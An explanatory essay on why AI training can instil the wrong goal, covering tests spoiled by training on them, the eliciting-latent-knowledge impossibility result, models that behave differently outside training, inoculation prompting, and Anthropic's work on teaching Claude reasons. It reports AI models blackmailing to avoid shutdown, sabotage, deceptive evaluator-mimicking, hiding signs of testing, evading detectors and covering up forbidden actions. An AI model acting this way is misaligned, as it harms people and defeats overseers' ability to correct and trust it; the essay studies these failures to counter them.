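Suppose a model is equally likely to have the intended goal or to be a reward-seeker, and that 90% of models with the intended goal pass a new test, compared with 10% of reward-seekers. A pass raises the probability that the model has the intended goal from 50% to 90%. If developers then train on the test until 90% of reward-seekers also pass, the pass rate rises, but a pass leaves the probability at 50% and so no longer provides any information about the goal.

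Developers can spoil a test without training on it directly. One participant in the discussion of the toy environment worries about laboratories that adjust their training by hand until a model stops mentioning that it is being tested. Choosing the version of a model that scores best on an audit has a similar effect, because it favours versions that have learned to hide the problem. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against a model's written reasoning, or against detectors that read its internal activity, may teach the model to avoid detection. While that reasoning remains readable, they are using it to check other detection methods.

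Højmark and colleagues suggest a safer use for the gap, as an early warning during training. A sudden rise in the gap could indicate that the grader has started to reward something the developers did not intend, and they could then find and repair the faulty tasks. This would target the grader's mistakes, which are the examples that favour reward-seeking. To learn whether the repair had worked, the developers would need another test that they had not used to find or fix the problem.

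## When no available example separates the goals

Suppose developers train a language model to classify code as correct or incorrect, using labels from an engineer who judges most code reliably but misses some subtle bugs. The model could do well by reporting what it has worked out about the code, or by predicting the engineer's label. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu gave the name eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) to the problem of training a model to report what it knows rather than what a human checker would believe. "Latent" here means hidden from the people asking the questions.

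| Code | Model that reports what it knows | Model that predicts the engineer | Engineer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "Correct" | "Correct" | "Correct" |
| Obvious bug | "Incorrect" | "Incorrect" | "Incorrect" |
| Subtle bug the engineer misses | "Incorrect" | "Correct" | "Correct" |

Only the last row separates the two goals, and its label is wrong. If developers leave such code out of training, every remaining label fits both goals. If they include it, the labels favour the model that predicts the engineer. That model need not seek reward, since it may simply have learned to answer as a human expert would.

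Better tools can make a hidden fact checkable. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope and corrected its predicted position by one degree. A new debugging tool might similarly reveal some of the bugs that the engineer misses. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

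### What the impossibility result says

Friedl and colleagues first define when training cannot tell two goals apart. Let U be the reward that the developers use, U′ some other goal, and S the set of situations available for training. Training is *ambiguous* between U and U′ if, in every situation in S,

the policies that maximise U = the policies that maximise U′

The mazes with cheese in the corner were ambiguous in this sense.

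Their lemma concerns a training method that may produce any agent that is optimal in S. Suppose training is ambiguous between U and U′, and that somewhere outside S every policy that maximises U′ does very badly by U. The method may then produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal, because an agent that pursues U′ everywhere is also optimal in S.

To apply this to ELK, Friedl and colleagues define an answer as *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable given what it has observed. A football referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy will occasionally make an honest call that is wrong. They prove that truthfulness and honesty coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the answer. Rewarding true answers therefore also rewards honesty in such an agent, provided someone can identify the true answers.

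Two theorems cover fallible evaluators, where the evaluator is whoever or whatever checks the answers. The first assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Every agent that is optimal under that feedback is then dishonest, because it gives the answers the evaluator believes. If the engineer mislabels 1% of the training code in a predictable way, honest answers earn 99% of the possible reward, while predicting the engineer's labels earns all of it. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because no agent can predict them. Real training also stops short of the maximum reward, so an honest model could persist despite earning 1% less, just as a proxy persisted in the mazes when distinguishing levels were rare.

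The second theorem, the impossibility result, assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training method does not distinguish between agents that are optimal in training. The method may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. Perfect labels do not prevent this, because the honest answer and the engineer's answer are always the same on code that the engineer can judge.

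### What the result leaves open

The theorem shows that training *may* produce the wrong agent, but not how likely that is. It rules out a guarantee of the right agent only for methods that judge agents by their behaviour in training and do not favour any one optimally behaving agent over another. Ordinary training favours some rules over others, but it is hard to say which goal that would help here. Predicting what the engineer would say seems harder than reporting on the code alone, because it also requires a model of the engineer's blind spots. But a network pretrained on human writing has already had a lot of practice at predicting what people would say.

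The theorem also doesn't cover methods that look inside the model. If developers could read a model's beliefs, they could compare them with its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on using such readings as feedback, but they don't offer a solution.

The framework also makes several assumptions that make the developers' task easier. The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and every question is about the value of one of them. A very capable system might use concepts that don't correspond to any of ours, and then it is unclear what an honest answer would be. The framework also assumes that the evaluator understands perfectly how the world works and errs only because it cannot observe everything. The theorems that link capability to an accurate model of the world also require that the agent's answers not affect anything the reward depends on, so they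 fit an agent that reports the weather better than one whose advice people follow.

Economists' methods for getting people to reveal what they know don't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the bidder's goals are fixed and the winner gets the object. Solving ELK instead requires training that shapes the model's goals, so that it answers honestly later, when no reward depends on the answer.

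### A model that can tell training from deployment

A model can also fit every training example and behave differently elsewhere if it recognises which tasks come from training. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built small language models that fail in this way, so that researchers could study the failure under controlled conditions:

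1. They took multiple-choice questions and put the words "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each.
2. They wrote answers for two characters. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, and Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name.
3. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 1,500 of these answers, half from each character, until it replied as either one about half the time.
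4. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning on A |
|---|---|---|
| Replies as Alice | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Accuracy on questions labelled A | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy on questions labelled B | 40% | 0% |

The model could still answer the questions, since they were the same under both labels. Training had selected Alice, who refuses on B. When the researchers trained on B instead, the model behaved like Bob and its accuracy on A fell sharply.

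They explain this by treating the model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has a share wᵢ of the replies, proportional to e^ηᵢ, and earns an average reward rᵢ on the training tasks. Reinforcement learning then changes each η at the rate

wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. If Alice gets 60% of the A questions right and Bob refuses them all, r̄ is 0.3 when their shares are equal. Alice's η rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate.

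The formula also shows that training can strengthen one policy more than another that does equally well. Suppose 20% of replies come from a policy that answers everywhere, 40% from Alice and 40% from Bob. On A questions the first policy earns the same reward as Alice, so no example separates the two, but Alice's η rises twice as fast because her share is twice as large. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that among policies tied for the highest reward, the ratio of a larger share to a smaller one keeps growing, as long as some other policy earns less. So in this simplified setting, when two goals fit the data equally well, training increases the relative advantage of the one that started with the larger share.

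In one of two further experiments that extended the design, the model learned 20 policies, each of which answered under three of six labels and refused under the others. Reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E.

In the other, the labels were years. The three policies were to answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones, and the model started out mostly following the 2024 policy. It followed the 2025 policy 81% of the time after training on 2025 questions, and the 2026 policy 96% of the time after training on 2026 questions. Its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. This is a problem for online training, a proposed safeguard in which developers regularly retrain a model on its most recent tasks, because each update fixed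 the model's behavior only for the year the developers had just seen.

None of these mixtures contained the intended policy, which answers everywhere, so training could only pick the best of the policies the researchers had included. The experiments therefore show that such a failure is possible but provide little evidence about how likely it is. The main result held for a 27-billion-parameter model, and also when the researchers replaced the artificial labels with two different sets of questions, but they found it difficult to combine several such changes in one experiment.

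Even so, an ordinary model may well start out with some policies that depend on context. A distinguishing example would then have to look like deployment to the model, which developers can only partly achieve, for example by removing dates from prompts. They can also try to influence which policy has an advantage at the start of training, or how much of what a model learns in training carries over to ordinary use.

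### Naming the unwanted trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting takes the second approach. Developers leave the flawed training answers unchanged but add an instruction that asks for the flaw, then remove that instruction when they use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) published the idea in the same month, in separate papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

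In a direct test with a known proxy, Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 by how positive they were. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the review's topics, which made the link easy to learn. The test data reversed this link, so a model that gave higher scores for ambiance would do badly.

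The inoculated models were trained on the same reviews and scores, plus a sentence such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews". On the reversed test, without that sentence, they were much more accurate than a model trained on the plain data. The best of six such sentences recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading link. Sentences that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing. Adding a warning only at test time made little difference.

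The method also worked when every training example fitted both goals. Gemma 2B Instruct was trained on conversations in which a user proposed an answer to an arithmetic problem and the model praised the user, agreed, and worked through the solution. Because the user was always right, ordinary training made the model agree with wrong answers later. Adding a note to the training prompts that the user's solution was correct reduced this later agreement with wrong answers, though it usually also slightly lowered accuracy on the task. The effect depended heavily on the note's wording, with "Behave as if the above solution is correct" working far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

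Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's behaviour in general. Wichers and colleagues turn a similar idea into a formula:

change in the trait = k × (level in the training answers − level the instruction already produces)

The left side is the change in ordinary use, without the instruction. The factor k measures how far the effects of training carry over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it, and was close to 1 in a small test with GPT-4.1 mini. Suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 for flattery, and the training answers score 80. Training without the instruction would raise the model's score to 80. If an instruction raises the score to 60 before training, training has to add only 20, and with k = 1 the model ends at 30 in ordinary use. If the instruction raised the score to 80, the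 model would stay at 10 in ordinary use.

Developers can therefore choose an instruction easily by trying several on the untrained model and keeping the one that brings out the unwanted trait most strongly. In the restaurant experiment, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait and its later success was 0.90. In three other experiments, it was between 0.57 and 0.69.

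The formula applies to the wanted trait too, so an instruction that brings out both traits during training will suppress both in ordinary use. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on empathetic and playful answers, with an instruction to be playful. The model did not become more playful in ordinary use, but it did not learn empathy either, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic. When the answers were playful and brief and the instruction was to be brief, the model kept nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. An instruction to write long answers might suppress completeness as well as length, because asking for length tends to produce more complete answers.

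Inoculation had other side effects in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. Both became more likely to show the unwanted behaviour when prompted to, and one also complied more often with harmful requests in general. Early results suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training.

Tan and colleagues found that the trait remains in the model and can come back. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this broader misbehaviour for three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. But some prompts after training brought the broader misbehaviour back, including one that only described the kind of code the model writes.

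Inoculation is meant to work without an example that separates the goal from the proxy, and it can also tolerate labels that reward the wrong thing. But the developers must know what the proxy is and describe it well. Tan and colleagues loosened this requirement slightly in a test where a secret string of characters triggered bad behaviour. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" protected the model without identifying the string.

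The obvious version for ELK would tell the model during training to answer as the engineer would, then later ask it what is true. Neither paper tests this. The training would permit honest answers but never show the model one that differs from the engineer's, so it would work only if the model already had a separate idea of the truth and used it when asked.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

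Developers can also try to change which goal a model favours before giving it the examples, by explaining what they want and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an assistant learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the assistant could use for blackmail.

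Most of Claude 4's training in good behaviour was ordinary chat, without the tools the assistant had in the dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues think the model therefore fell back on what it had absorbed in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AIs. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the assistant had a name other than Claude. One would expect this if some of its good behaviour depended on context, as it did in the mixtures of policies.

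The researchers first tried training on cases like the test. Claude generated thousands of scenarios in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers kept only the responses in which the assistant didn't take it. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

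| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Assistant resists the temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Assistant resists and discusses its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second and third rows show the same decision and differ mainly in how fully the assistant explains it. To get the fuller explanations, the researchers gave Claude an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics and act openly, then removed that instruction before training.

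The advice examples in the last row were much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it. Claude wrote each situation and a first answer, then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, so almost all of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

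Training on the larger set of test-like cases and training on the advice examples gave equally good scores on the three tests. But on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice did best. A model trained on dilemmas like those in the tests could have learned to resist temptation only in similar scenes, or it could have learned something broader, and the three tests could not distinguish the two.

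Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a larger example. Anthropic trained it on the artificial dilemmas, and its rate of blackmail was close to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in many other ways.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, using the same kind of synthetic document training that Højmark and colleagues used to implant beliefs about graders. None of the stories was about blackmail, and many were about difficult conversations. Training on both the documents and the stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate test, a smaller model that had read documents about the constitution kept its advantage through later reinforcement learning, even though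 the reinforcement learning used only tasks about avoiding harm.

Training on documents can teach a model to recite principles without acting on them. The experimental models that had learned the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had absorbed some of it. But the models answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

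Like inoculation, this approach is meant to work without a distinguishing example for each situation that matters. The advice examples don't strictly separate a model that acts ethically from one that only talks about ethics. They seem to have worked because pretraining had already linked what a character says about ethics to what the character does. It also doesn't require anyone to name the proxy. However, the approach depends heavily on the other two conditions. The model must be able to represent the intended goal, and someone must judge which answers express it well. Claude Sonnet 4 made that judgement in these experiments, and the final rewrite shows how much the results depended on it.

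Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. They also say that their audits cannot rule out situations in which even Claude Opus 4.5 would choose a catastrophic action. Since the audits observe only behaviour, a model that recognised them as tests could pass for the wrong reasons.

### How far the lessons carry

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging judgement in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from Anthropic's interpretability team, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement is based on experience, not an experiment, so it is hard to compare with the percentages above. It also came after further incidents in which Claude and other AI systems carried out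 cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found narrow learning when they trained on cases similar to the test cases, and their better results come from comparing methods on older models. A method can generalize better than the alternatives and still leave gaps in situations that nobody audited.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give some evidence for optimism in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But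 Chen and colleagues chose problems that public benchmarks can already measure, so nobody had to rely on a fallible judge to tell whether a method worked. They give eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is hard to supervise this way.

For such tasks, developers may need evidence beyond a model's behaviour. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch a bad motive by reading what a model writes. The team is therefore focusing on tools that inspect a model's internal activity, including some that translate it into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
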